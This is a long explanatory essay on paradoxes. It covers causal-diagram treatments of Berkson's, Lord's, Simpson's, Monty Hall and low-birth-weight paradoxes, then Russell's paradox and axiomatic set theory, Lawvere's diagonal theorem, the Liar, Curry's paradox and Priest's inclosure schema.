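In 1946 the medical statistician Joseph Berkson warned that unrelated diseases can appear linked in hospital records. Suppose two diseases each affect 10 per cent of people independently, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have both diseases, 90 have only the first and 90 have only the second, so the hospital has 190 patients. Of the 100 patients with the first disease, 10 also have the second. But all 90 patients without the first disease have the second, since otherwise they would not have been admitted. The first disease therefore seems to protect people from the second. Admission is a collider because both diseases cause it, and studying only hospital patients holds it fixed.

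The low-birth-weight paradox was harder to explain. Babies with a low birth weight die much more often than others, and mothers who smoke are more likely to have such babies. Yet in 1971 the biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy reported that, among these babies, those whose mothers smoked died less often, so smoking seemed to protect them.

Sonia Hernández-Díaz and colleagues gave a causal explanation in 2006. Birth weight is a mediator between smoking and death, but it is also a collider, because other things, such as birth defects, lower a baby's weight too. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Take 10,000 babies whose mothers smoke and 10,000 whose mothers do not. In each group, 100 babies have a defect that always makes them small and kills half of them. Among the other babies of non-smokers, 400 are small and 1 per cent of these die. Smoking raises those two figures to 900 and 2 per cent.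 The results for small babies are then:

- Non-smokers: 54 of 500 die, or 10.8 per cent.
- Smokers: 68 of 1,000 die, or 6.8 per cent.

Smoking protects nobody in this example, and it doubles the risk for small babies without a defect. But a smoker's small baby is probably small because of the smoking, while a non-smoker's is more likely to have a more dangerous condition, such as a defect. This may not explain the whole difference in the real data. That depends on how common and deadly the other causes are, which the diagram doesn't show.

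The Monty Hall problem, which the statistician Steve Selvin posed in 1975, has the same structure. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. You pick door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens another door with a goat behind it, choosing at random if there are two. This time the host opens door 3. You are now twice as likely to win if you switch to door 2, though most people think switching makes no difference. The car was equally likely to be behind each door at the start, but the host always opens door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and does so only half the time if it is behind door 1.

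The host's choice of door is a common effect of your choice and the position of the car, so seeing it links two things that were independent. In 2004 the psychologists Bruce Burns and Mareike Wieth proposed that this is why people find the problem so hard. But causal diagrams don't deserve credit for the solution. Selvin had solved the problem with ordinary probability, and it doesn't involve predicting the effect of an intervention. The diagram also doesn't determine the odds. If the host opens one of the other two doors blindly and happens to reveal a goat, switching makes no difference, although what the host reveals still depends on both your choice and the position of the car.

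### Lord's paradox

In 1967 the psychologist Frederic Lord imagined a university that weighs its students in September and again in June. Suppose the men average 70 kilograms both times and the women 60. Individual weights change, however. Within each sex, students who are above or below the average in September are, on average, half as far from it in June.

One statistician compares average gains, finds that both are zero, and concludes that the year affected men and women alike. Another compares men and women who started at the same weight. Among those who started at 65 kilograms, the men weigh 67.5 in June on average and the women 62.5, so the men ended up 5 kilograms heavier. Each method looks reasonable. Lord concluded that with such data no procedure could properly allow for differences that existed beforehand.

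In 2016 Pearl replied that the two statisticians were answering different questions. A student's sex affects initial weight, which affects final weight, so initial weight is a mediator. The first statistician found the total effect of sex on weight gain, which is zero. The second found the direct effect, which excludes any effect through initial weight. Both are right if initial and final weight have no hidden common cause.

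Howard Wainer and Lisa Brown later changed the story to compare two dining halls with different diets. If heavier students tend to choose one hall, initial weight becomes a confounder instead of a mediator, so the second statistician is right to adjust for it and the first is wrong. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie called the second statistician "unambiguously correct".

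The statistician Stephen Senn disagreed. In *Red herrings and the art of cause fishing* (2019), he pointed out that each hall serves only one diet, so the study compares two halls, however many students eat in them. Any other difference between the halls could be mistaken for an effect of the diet. The second statistician's estimate is correct only if initial and final weight are related in the same way between halls as within them, and two halls are too few to test that. Senn simulated twenty pairs of halls in which one diet always made students 5 kilograms lighter than the other would have. When the halls also varied for other reasons, the results looked very precise but often showed the wrong diet making students lighter.

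Pearl answered in a blog post, *Lord's Paradox* (2019), that the two methods would still disagree even with data on infinitely many students, so sampling error does not cause the paradox. Working out whether frequencies can reveal an effect is a separate task from estimating those frequencies from a sample. Pearl added that the verdict holds only for the diagram in the book. If the halls have effects of their own, analysts should add them to the diagram and adjust for them too.

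That last remedy isn't available in Lord's story, because each hall serves only one diet and nobody can compare two diets within the same hall. In a comment under Senn's post, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland observed that even assigning the diets to the two halls at random would provide almost no information, since it would only decide the direction of the confounding. Pearl's separation of the two tasks explains why the statisticians disagree, but Senn is right that the book could leave a reader far too confident in the second statistician's answer.

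### Were the diagrams necessary?

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, a 1979 report that became a journal article in 1981, Lindley and Novick had already worked out which table to use in two contrasting cases. In their main example, 20 of 40 treated patients recovered, compared with 16 of 40 untreated patients. But untreated patients recovered more often among both men (70 per cent against 60) and women (30 per cent against 20).

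Lindley and Novick's central concept was exchangeability. A group of units, such as patients, is exchangeable if your probabilities for their results stay the same however you shuffle the units. Lindley and Novick judged that, for predicting recovery, a new patient would be exchangeable with past patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. If the new patient's sex is unknown and does not affect the choice of treatment, the patient is equally likely to be male or female whether treated or not. The chance of recovery is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 with treatment, and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5 without it. Lindley and Novick were using what is now called the adjustment formula, fourteen years before the back-door criterion.

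Then they kept the numbers but replaced the patients with plants. Treated and untreated patients became white and black varieties, recovery became a high yield, and sex became height. A plant's variety affects how tall it grows, so height and yield are jointly exchangeable between a new plant and past plants of the same variety. The combined table is now the right one, and the farmer should plant the white variety.

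Lindley and Novick considered explaining the difference in terms of causes, but decided against it because the concept "does not seem to be well-defined". Pearl replies that causal knowledge guided their judgements anyway. They knew that a treatment doesn't change a patient's sex and that a plant's variety affects its height, but had no notation to express this. According to Pearl, Lindley later regretted the choice.

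*Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) works through a similar table and gets the same answer from Pearl's rules as from ordinary Bayesian inference, as long as both start from the same causal assumptions. This suggests that the distinction between seeing and doing is essential, and that diagrams are one good way of writing it down. Their main advantage is that they provide a general rule, whereas Lindley and Novick had to judge each case separately.

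The marketing scientist Kevin Gray doubted that there was any paradox left to dissolve. In a published debate with Pearl, *Statistics, Causality, and What Claims are Difficult to Swallow* (Pearl and Gray, 2018), he said that statisticians have long learned to look out for Simpson's paradox and that "There is nothing mysterious about it". Pearl answered that knowing when to look out for a paradox is different from knowing what to do when it appears. The history supports Pearl, since the first published explanations of the paradox gave no general rule for choosing between the combined table and the subgroup tables.

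### Where does the diagram come from?

A more serious objection is that the diagram has to come from outside the data. Christensen shows that a statistical model can fit equally well whether treatment causes recovery or recovery causes treatment, and thinks it unsafe to infer causes without a randomised experiment. Pearl accepts that causal assumptions go beyond the data, but holds that no conclusion about effects is possible without them. On this view, a diagram at least makes the assumptions explicit, so other people can dispute them.

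This is a good reply, but it implies that the diagrams achieved less than it may seem. Researchers can use them to see which assumptions would settle the paradox, but not to check whether those assumptions are true. *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) deals with the case where nobody has observed the common cause. Different hidden causes then give different answers, so researchers have many options to choose from instead of two tables.

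Armistead (2014), in *Resurrecting the Third Variable*, objected that Pearl was too quick to set aside third variables that are not causes, since they can still carry useful information about how a study was done or about things nobody measured. Armistead also argued that sometimes neither table is trustworthy, and Pearl agrees that in some diagrams neither gives the effect. They disagree partly about aims, because a variable that one should leave out when estimating a total effect can still be useful for other purposes.

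Recent work has also found reversals that don't fit Pearl's account. In *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* (2025), Dong, Cai and Zhao describe causal cases without confounding, even in the broad sense that covers mediators and colliders. One arises when chance changes in a biological population link two traits. Another comes from treating a badly chosen total as a single cause, and a third from individuals affecting one another. Dong, Cai and Zhao call the paradox "a symptom with many aetiologies" and doubt that one analysis can cover all the cases.

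The same paper defends Pearl against the marble example by arguing that such strong accidental associations are rare in practice, and it grants that his analysis covers a broad range of cases. The Stanford entry, revised in June 2026, describes the debate over Pearl's diagnosis as ongoing. Even for Simpson's paradox alone, then, one insight seems to explain most of the important cases, but not every case.

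### One mechanism or one toolkit?

The five paradoxes fall into two overlapping families with different faults. In Simpson's and Lord's paradoxes, the analyst has to decide whether to compare whole groups or only cases with the same value of a third variable, and the answer depends on whether that variable is a confounder or a mediator. Berkson's paradox and the Monty Hall problem involve colliders. The low-birth-weight paradox belongs partly to each family, since birth weight is both a mediator and a collider.

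| Paradox | First described | Causal treatment | Usual role of the third variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson's | 1899–1951 | 1987–1993 | Confounder or mediator |
| Berkson's | 1946 | 1980s | Collider |
| Lord's | 1967 | 2008–2016 | Mediator or confounder |
| Low birth weight | 1971 | 2006 | Mediator and collider |
| Monty Hall | 1975 | 2004 | Collider |

Simpson's paradox emerged gradually. Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 described associations that appear or disappear when groups are combined. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave an example of a full reversal in 1934, and Edward Simpson wrote the best-known paper in 1951. Colin Blyth first called it a paradox in 1972. The philosophers Gürol Irzik and Eric Meyer analysed it with an older kind of causal diagram in 1987, six years before Pearl's criterion.

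Whether this counts as a single insight depends on how broadly we describe it. The distinction between seeing and doing dissolves Simpson's and Lord's paradoxes, but someone who fully understood it could still be puzzled by Berkson's paradox. The rules for diagrams are broader. They specify which paths carry an association once certain variables are fixed, so they cover confounders, mediators and colliders without a separate repair for each paradox. It seems fair to call these rules one insight, though they are closer to a theory than to the correction of a single mistake.

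Some people noticed a cluster before the diagrams became common. Lindley and Novick brought Lord's work into their discussion of Simpson's paradox, and in a 1983 chapter Novick called Lord's paradox central to all statistical inference. In *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) grouped these two under the name "reversal paradox" with suppression, in which adding a variable to an analysis strengthens or reverses an association. Onyebuchi Arah replied in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox* that reversals are common and unsurprising in themselves, and that the paradoxes are causal.

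The shared theme was a rough guide. Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, argued that Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox and suppression do not even have the same algebra. Gilthorpe and Tu (2020) replied in *Response to*, accepting that Lord's paradox can differ but maintaining that all three raise the same question of when an adjustment is valid. Berkson's paradox and Monty Hall were not part of this group. *The Book of Why* puts both in the same chapter as Simpson's and Lord's, but by then Pearl had been working with colliders for more than thirty years. People had noticed a resemblance between two of the five paradoxes in advance, and the solution connected the rest to them.

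## Did a new idea of what a set is dissolve the paradoxes of set theory?

In 1908, before anyone had solved the paradoxes of set theory, Bertrand Russell grouped them with paradoxes about numbers, definitions and truth, and traced them all to one fault. Most logicians later decided that he had grouped too many together. A new account of which sets exist removed some of the paradoxes but not the others.

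A set is a collection that counts as one object, so it can belong to other sets. In the late nineteenth century the German logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic. His system implied naive comprehension, the principle that for every condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it.

### One assumption and three contradictions

Russell's paradox refutes this principle in three lines:

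1. By naive comprehension, there is a set R of all sets that are not members of themselves.
2. So any set x is a member of R if and only if x is not a member of x.
3. R is a set, so R is a member of R if and only if R is not a member of R.

Russell wrote to Frege about the problem in 1902, when the second volume of Frege's main work had almost finished printing. Frege added an appendix, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo's Axiomatization of Set Theory* (2013) quotes. If some concepts have no set, he asked, "how are the exceptions to be recognised?"

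Georg Cantor, who founded the theory of infinite sets, proved that every set has more subsets than members. For example, a set of three things has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set. Cantor's paradox is that a set of all sets would contradict this theorem. Each of its subsets would also be one of its members, so it could not have more subsets than members. According to the historian Gregory Moore, in *The roots of Russell's paradox*, Russell extracted his own paradox from Cantor's.

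The Burali-Forti paradox, which dates from 1897, concerns ordinal numbers. Ordinals measure the length of well-orderings, arrangements in which every non-empty part has a first member. The first ordinal after the finite ones (0, 1, 2 and so on) is ω, the length of that whole endless sequence. The next, ω + 1, is the length of that sequence with one more item at the end. The ordinals before any given ordinal form a sequence whose length is that ordinal. For example, the three ordinals 0, 1 and 2 come before 3.

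Now suppose there is a set of all ordinals. Arranged by size, it is well-ordered, so its length is some ordinal Ω. The ordinals before Ω already form a sequence of length Ω. But the set also contains Ω itself, so it must be longer than Ω.

All three arguments depend on naive comprehension for the set they use. By 1903 Russell had identified this principle as the source of his contradiction, but he did not know what to replace it with. He wrote that "our real difficulties begin" with the question of which conditions determine a set and which do not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Zermelo's Axiomatization of Set Theory*. Finding the common source had taken about two years, but it did not supply the missing insight.

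### Russell's vicious circle

Russell's 1908 paper, *Mathematical Logic as Based on the Theory of Types*, listed seven contradictions. They included his own paradox, Burali-Forti's, the Liar ("This sentence is false"), Berry's puzzle about the least number that no short phrase specifies, and a paradox about definitions that Jules Richard had published in 1905.

Richard's paradox starts with a list, in alphabetical order, of every English phrase that defines a real number. We then define a new number between 0 and 1 whose nth decimal digit is 1 if the nth decimal digit of the nth number on the list is 0, and 0 otherwise. If the list began with 0.500…, 0.333… and 0.140…, the new number would begin 0.001. It differs from every number on the list in at least one digit. Yet we have just defined it with an English phrase, so it should be on the list.

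Russell noticed that all seven contradictions involve self-reference. In *The Theory of Logical Types*, he and the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead traced them more exactly to the assumption that a collection can have members definable only in terms of the whole collection (Whitehead and Russell, 1910). They proposed the vicious-circle principle: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection". Russell's set R involves all sets, so it cannot be one of them. Richard's definition involves all definitions of real numbers, so it cannot be one of those either.

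The theory of types turns this principle into rules of grammar. Individuals are at the bottom, classes of individuals are one level up, classes of those classes come next, and so on. A class can have members only from the level below. The statement that a class is a member of itself is therefore meaningless, rather than true or false, and so is the definition of R.

Russell also divided the properties at each level into orders. For example, the property of having all the qualities of a great general generalises over qualities, so it has a higher order than they do and cannot be one of them. Orders block Berry's and Richard's paradoxes, because a definition that mentions all definitions of one order must itself have a higher order.

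But the orders also blocked ordinary mathematics. One can define a real number as the set of all fractions below it. The least upper bound of a set S of real numbers is then the set of fractions that belong to at least one member of S. This definition generalises over real numbers, so the bound has a higher order than the numbers it bounds. Calculus requires every bounded set of real numbers to have a least upper bound of the same order as its members, and Russell's rules no longer guaranteed one.

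Russell restored the missing theorems by adding the axiom of reducibility, according to which for every property there is one of the lowest order that holds of exactly the same things. But it is hard to see why logic should guarantee that such properties exist, and Russell later defended the axiom mainly by arguing that mathematics needed it. He had also been reluctant to adopt types. In *Russell's zigzag path to the ramified theory of types*, Urquhart describes five years in which Russell tried and rejected one scheme after another.

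### Zermelo's separation axiom

Also in 1908, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a list of axioms that avoids levels. It replaces naive comprehension with the axiom of separation, under which, for any existing set a and any definite property, there is a set of exactly those members of a that have the property. Other axioms supply sets to start from, including an infinite set, the set of all subsets of any given set, and the union of any set of sets.

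Russell's argument then becomes a harmless proof that there is no set of all sets. For any set M, let M₀ be the set of the members of M that are not members of themselves. If M₀ were a member of M, it would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. So M₀ is not a member of M, and M does not contain every set. Cantor's paradox also disappears, since it depends on there being a set of all sets.

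Zermelo did not treat Burali-Forti's paradox separately, because his system had no general definition of an ordinal. John von Neumann supplied one in 1923, defining each ordinal as the set of all smaller ordinals: 0 is the empty set, 1 is {0}, 2 is {0, 1}, and so on. A set of all ordinals would fit this definition and so be an ordinal itself. It would then be a member of itself and therefore smaller than itself, which is impossible. The argument that had produced the paradox thus became a proof that no set contains all the ordinals.

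Zermelo had a reason to write the axioms apart from the paradoxes, because his 1904 proof that every set has a well-ordering had caused an outcry. The proof relied on what he later called the axiom of choice, which says that for any set of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set with exactly one member from each. The French mathematician Émile Borel objected that Zermelo gave no rule for making the choices. Others thought the proof's reasoning was dangerously close to the reasoning behind Burali-Forti's paradox.

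Zermelo submitted a new proof of the well-ordering theorem, with a long reply to his critics, two weeks before he submitted his axioms, which include the axiom of choice. Moore concluded in 1982 that Zermelo wrote the axioms mainly to secure this theorem, a judgement that *Axiom of limitation of size* quotes.

Zermelo described his task as restricting the old principles enough to exclude all contradictions while keeping "all that is valuable in this theory". He therefore chose the axioms partly for their fit with known results. By the standard that applied to Ptolemy's finished system, their success in blocking the known paradoxes is unsurprising and so only weak evidence that he had found the right idea of a set. He also admitted that he could not prove the axioms consistent. It is better evidence that mathematicians have since used the axioms and their extensions for more than a century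 without finding a contradiction.

### Ramsey splits the cluster

In 1925 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that Russell had put two kinds of paradox together. One can state Russell's and Burali-Forti's paradoxes using only terms such as "class", "member" and "number". The Liar and the paradoxes of Berry and Richard also need words such as "true", "names" or "defines", which concern language and what it means. Ramsey thought that the fault might lie in our ideas about language rather than in logic or mathematics. (The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano had already remarked in 1906 that Richard's paradox belonged to linguistics.)

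If so, the levels of type theory are enough to block the paradoxes about sets, and mathematicians can drop the orders, along with the axiom of reducibility. Ramsey also denied that the circle Russell had condemned was always vicious. We can pick out a man as the tallest in a group he belongs to. The description refers to everyone in the group, including him, but this does no harm because the description does not create him.

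Zermelo had answered Henri Poincaré in much the same way. Poincaré, who also blamed circular definitions, complained that Zermelo had built a wall to keep intruders out without checking whether there were any inside. Zermelo held that a definition only singles out an object whose existence the axioms already guarantee, and that circular definitions are common in standard mathematics, such as the definition of the least upper bound. Since harmless definitions can also be circular, circularity alone cannot cause the paradoxes.

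Zermelo's system is a good test of Ramsey's division. The real numbers form a legitimate set. If "definable by an English phrase" were an acceptable property, separation would give us the set of definable real numbers, and Richard's argument could proceed. That set is tiny compared with the set of all real numbers, so its size is not the problem. Zermelo had to exclude the property itself, by requiring properties to be "definite".

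His explanation of "definite" was vague. Hermann Weyl in 1910 and Thoralf Skolem in 1922 proposed a precise version, in which the acceptable properties are those expressible in a formal language whose only basic relations are membership and identity. English phrases and what they define are not part of that language. This keeps Richard's paradox out of set theory, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the argument in English. To explain that, people turned to theories of truth and meaning, such as the numbered truth words that Quine described.

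Ramsey's division became the usual view, although Graham Priest rejects it, as Slater notes in *The Fallacy in Russell's Schema*. If the usual view is right, Russell was correct that some of the paradoxes on his list have a common source, but wrong that all of them do. He had relied on self-reference, which both of Ramsey's groups share.

### Sets in stages

Zermelo's axioms specify which sets exist but do little to explain why naive comprehension fails. The iterative conception offers an explanation. Sets appear in stages, and at each stage we get every possible set of things from earlier stages. If we begin with nothing, the only set at stage 1 is the empty set. Stage 2 adds the set whose only member is the empty set, for a total of two. By stage 3 there are 4 sets, by stage 4 there are 16, and by stage 5 there are 65,536. Infinite stages follow all the finite ones, without end.

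On this picture Russell's set never appears:

1. A set appears only after all its members have appeared.
2. No set can therefore be a member of itself, since it would have to appear before it appeared.
3. Russell's condition is thus true of every set, and R would have to be the set of all sets.
4. R could appear only after every set had appeared. But R would be one of those sets, so there is no stage at which it can appear.

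Similarly, no stage contains a set of all the ordinals. At any stage, the ordinals that appeared earlier form a set, which is a new ordinal by von Neumann's definition. Since every stage adds an ordinal, no stage comes after all of them.

Someone who thinks of sets in this way has no reason to expect that "is a set" or "is an ordinal" determines a set, and that expectation produced the paradoxes. "Appear" is a metaphor, since presumably nobody makes sets and they do not come into being one after another. Defenders usually mean that a set depends on its members and not the other way round. Critics can reasonably ask what this dependence is, and why a set could not depend on itself.

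Zermelo described a universe of sets in layers in 1930, twenty-two years after his first list of axioms. Kurt Gödel in the 1940s and George Boolos in 1971 did much to present this picture as the idea behind the axioms. So mathematicians had a working repair long before they had a widely accepted account of why it worked.

A later paradox, hypergame, offers a modest test. William Zwicker described it in 1987, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) explains it. The first player chooses any two-player game that is certain to end after finitely many moves, and the second player makes the first move in that game. Hypergame lasts only one move longer than the chosen game, so it must end too, and the first player may therefore choose hypergame itself. But then the players can keep choosing hypergame for ever.

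The iterative conception deals with Zwicker's hypergame paradox without a new rule. If we represent games as sets, hypergame would have to appear after every game it offers, so it could not offer itself. But the paradox is similar to Burali-Forti's, so dealing with it is weaker evidence for the conception than dealing with a new kind of paradox would be.

### One insight or several restrictions?

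Even for the paradoxes about sets, there are possible replacements for naive comprehension other than the iterative conception. Russell had already considered three approaches in *On Some Difficulties in the Theory of Transfinite Numbers and Order Types*, which he presented in December 1905. One could exclude conditions that are too complicated, exclude sets that are too big, or do without sets altogether.

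The idea that some collections are too big to be sets is now called limitation of size. Cantor had said something similar in letters of the 1890s, where he called the totality of all ordinals "inconsistent". In the 1920s von Neumann turned the idea into a single axiom: a collection fails to be a set exactly when it is as large as the whole universe of sets. This axiom implies separation, choice and replacement. Replacement is the principle that if we exchange each member of a set for some other object, the results also form a set.

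Replacement matters because Zermelo's original axioms were too weak. In the early 1920s Abraham Fraenkel and Skolem pointed out that these axioms provide larger and larger infinite sets but do not guarantee that a sequence of such sets is itself a set. Replacement guarantees this, and von Neumann needed it to prove that every well-ordering has an ordinal as its length.

Limitation of size explains replacement well, since exchanging each member of a set for something else cannot make the set bigger. It does not explain why the collection of all subsets of an infinite set, which is much larger than the set itself, is never too large to be a set. The iterative conception explains this easily, because all the subsets of a set are available by the next stage. But as Boolos pointed out, the basic account of stages does not imply replacement, which requires the stages to go on far enough. The standard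 axioms therefore seem to combine two ideas, each of which explains something that the other does not.

Quine's New Foundations (NF) is a more radical rival. He proposed it in 1937 as a simplification of type theory, in which every level above the lowest has its own empty class, numbers and universal class. Holmes (2015), in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent*, compares this repetition to a hall of mirrors. Quine merged the levels into one but kept the grammar of type theory as a test of which conditions determine a set.

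A condition passes the test if it is "stratified", meaning that we can give each variable a number so that wherever the condition contains "x is a member of y", y's number is one higher than x's, and wherever it contains "x = y", the two numbers are the same. "x is not a member of x" fails because x's number would have to be one higher than itself, so NF does not give us Russell's set. But "x = x" passes, and every set satisfies it, so NF has a set of all sets, which is a member of itself.

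NF avoids the other two paradoxes by giving up different steps. Cantor's proof that a set has more subsets than members uses an unstratified condition, so it does not apply to the universal set. NF also has a set of all ordinals, but Forster (2026) explains in *Ordinals in Quine's ML and the Burali-Forti Paradox* that it lacks the general principle that the ordinals before any ordinal form a sequence of exactly that length. Standard set theory keeps this principle and instead has no set of all ordinals.

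For decades nobody knew whether NF was consistent. Suspicion grew after J. Barkley Rosser derived Burali-Forti's paradox in a larger system that Quine had published in 1940, which added classes to NF. Quine had let the conditions that determine sets mention all classes, and trusted stratification to keep them safe. Hao Wang found the correction. In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that the axiom of choice is false in NF, so mathematicians who adopt the system lose a principle that many of them rely on. (In 1969 Ronald Jensen showed that a version of NF that allows many different objects without members is consistent, and compatible with choice.)

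NF itself is now known to be consistent if standard set theory is. Randall Holmes announced a proof in 2010, but it was so intricate that few people could check it. *New Foundations is consistent* (Wilshaw 2024) reports that the hard part has been verified in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The hard part is showing that a related system, tangled type theory, has a model. Holmes had shown in a 1995 paper that NF is consistent if and only if tangled type theory is.

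The proof shows that a theory can block all three paradoxes about sets and still have a universal set, but not that stratification captures what a set is. Holmes himself discourages attaching philosophical weight to stratification, and thinks that NF's philosophical appeal is "largely illusory". Forster (2025), in *Quine's Set Theory NF*, holds that NF goes beyond standard set theory rather than contradicting it, because the sets built up from below may obey the standard axioms even in a universe that also contains much bigger ones.

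Naive comprehension is false in NF and in the theories based on stages or size, which supports the view that the three paradoxes have a common source, but the theories differ in what they put in its place. When several ideas would each remove a whole cluster of paradoxes, researchers need to find only one of them, which is easier than finding a unique answer. But removing the paradoxes then does little to show which idea is right, so people have to judge the candidates by how well they explain the rest of the subject.

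## Must paradoxes with the same structure have the same solution?

Ramsey put Russell's paradox in one group and Grelling's paradox about "heterological" in another, yet the two arguments match step by step if we replace "set" with "adjective" and "contains" with "is true of". This resemblance is much closer than a shared theme such as self-reference, and exact enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it. The philosopher Graham Priest argues that paradoxes that share a form in this way should also share a solution.

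### One theorem behind many arguments

In 1969 the American mathematician F. William Lawvere derived arguments by Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski from a single theorem, in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (reprinted 2006). He used category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the maps between them. Noson Yanofsky restated the theorem for ordinary sets and functions in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003).

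Suppose a square table has one row and one column for each member of a set T. Each cell holds a value from a set Y, which might contain just 0 and 1, and f(x, t) is the entry in row x and column t. Let α be any rule that turns each value in Y into a value in Y, such as swapping 0 and 1. A fixed point of α is a value that α leaves unchanged.

By Lawvere's theorem, if every possible column of values appears somewhere in the table, then every such rule α has a fixed point. The proof takes four steps:

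1. Go down the diagonal of the table and apply α to each entry. This gives a column g, with g(x) = α(f(x, x)).
2. Every possible column appears in the table, so g is the column of some member t. That is, g(x) = f(x, t) for every x.
3. In row t, therefore, g(t) is both f(t, t) and α(f(t, t)).
4. So α(f(t, t)) = f(t, t), which makes f(t, t) a fixed point.

People mostly use the theorem in reverse. Swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point, so no table of 0s and 1s can contain every possible column, and the proof shows how to build a missing one. Here is a small example:

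| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal is 1, 0, 1, and swapping the 0s and 1s gives 0, 1, 0. This differs from column a in row a, from column b in row b, and from column c in row c, so it can't be any of the three columns. This kind of reasoning is called a diagonal argument.

Cantor's theorem follows. Suppose we match each member t of a set with a subset of that set, and make a table with 1 in row x and column t if x belongs to the subset matched with t, and 0 if it does not. The swapped diagonal then describes the subset of all members that do not belong to their own matched subsets. No column describes that subset, so any such matching leaves out at least one subset.

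The same argument shows that no program H can always determine correctly whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever, which Alan Turing proved in 1936. We can number all the programs and make a table with 1 in row n and column m if program m stops on input n, and 0 if it does not. If H existed, a programmer could write a program D that takes an input n and uses H to find the entry in row n and column n. If the entry is 0, D stops, and if it is 1, D runs for ever. D's column would therefore be the swapped diagonal, which is missing from the table. But every program has a column, so H cannot exist.

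For Russell's paradox, the rows and columns are sets, and the entry is 1 if the row's set is a member of the column's set. The theorem shows that no set contains exactly the sets that are not members of themselves, which is a paradox only for people who also believe naive comprehension. In a commentary on the 2006 reprint, Lawvere remarked that many people had found it hard to understand how Russell could turn Cantor's theorem into a "paradox". Yanofsky uses the same form to show that a program can print its own description, which is a useful result and neither a paradox nor a limitation.

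Yanofsky concluded that "there are really no paradoxes. There are limitations." This conclusion works well for sets and programs, where people can accept that the column is missing, but less well for language. "Heterological" seems to be a valid adjective, and an English phrase seems to define Richard's number, but the theorem implies that neither can be on its list. Yanofsky admits that Richard's paradox remains, "for reasons that are beyond the author".

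### The Liar and Curry's paradox

The Liar is the best-known paradox about language. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". The paradox relies on the T-schema, the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it states. For example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Applied to L, the schema implies that L is true if and only if L is not true.

Self-reference alone doesn't cause the trouble. "This sentence contains four words" refers to itself and is simply false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-reference also describes a paradox that Stephen Yablo published in 1985, which has no sentence that refers to itself. It is an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. If any sentence on the list were true, the next one would be untrue. But all the sentences after that would be untrue as well, which is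 just what the next one states, so it would also be true. Hence none of them is true. But then all the sentences after the first are untrue, so the first is true after all. (Some philosophers think that the list is circular in a less obvious way.)

Tarski proved that a language is inconsistent if it has names for all its own sentences, a truth word that obeys the T-schema, and classical logic. In his treatment, we can talk about truth in one language only by using a richer one, as with the numbered truth words that Quine described. Saul Kripke showed in 1975 how a language can contain its own truth word if some sentences are neither true nor false. We first give truth values to sentences that do not mention truth, then to sentences about the truth of those, and so on. When no more sentences can be given values this way, the Liar still has none.

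Lawvere's theorem helps compare these treatments. Tarski removed the troublesome column from the table, while Kripke gave negation a fixed point, since the negation of a sentence without a value has no value either. But the paradox returns with the sentence "This sentence is either false or without a value". The rule behind this sentence turns "true" into "false" and turns both "false" and "without a value" into "true", so it has no fixed point. Kripke's language avoids this paradox only because it can't express "without a value".

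No solution to the Liar is generally accepted. Terzian (2020), in *Sets, lies, and analogy*, counts the paradoxes about sets as solved and those about truth as unsolved. New proposals still appear, such as *Swyneshed Revisited* (2025), which develops a medieval idea that a sentence which falsifies itself is false even if things are as it states. On this view, the Liar is false, but we cannot infer from this that it is true.

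Curry's paradox, named after the logician Haskell Curry, does not need the word "not". Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then Santa Claus exists".

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then things are as C states: if C is true, Santa Claus exists.
3. From steps 1 and 2, Santa Claus exists.
4. So far we have shown that if C is true, Santa Claus exists.
5. But that is exactly what C states, so C is true.
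6. From steps 4 and 5, Santa Claus exists.

The same argument would prove any other claim. Restall (2008) argued in *Curry's Revenge* that Curry's paradox is very hard to avoid for people who try to solve the paradoxes by changing the rules of logic.

### Priest's inclosure schema

In 1994 Priest proposed a common form for the paradoxes of self-reference, based on an idea of Russell's from 1905. Priest (2010), in *Inclosures, Vagueness, and Self-Reference*, calls it the inclosure schema. It needs a collection Ω of all the things of some kind, a condition ψ on collections, and a function δ that produces an object from any collection that meets the condition. There are three requirements:

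- **Existence:** Ω exists and meets the condition ψ.
- **Transcendence:** if X is part of Ω and meets ψ, then δ(X) is not in X.
- **Closure:** for every such X, δ(X) is in Ω.

If X is only a small part of Ω, δ produces something new of the same kind, and no contradiction arises. But Ω counts as a part of itself, and when X is the whole of Ω, δ(Ω) both is and is not in Ω.

For Russell's paradox, Ω is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, δ(X) is X, and ψ holds of everything. Let X be any set whose members all belong to Ω. If X were a member of itself, it would belong to Ω, and then it would not be a member of itself. So X is not a member of itself, which is transcendence. X therefore belongs to Ω, which is closure. When X is Ω, it follows that Ω both is and is not a member of itself, which is Russell's contradiction.

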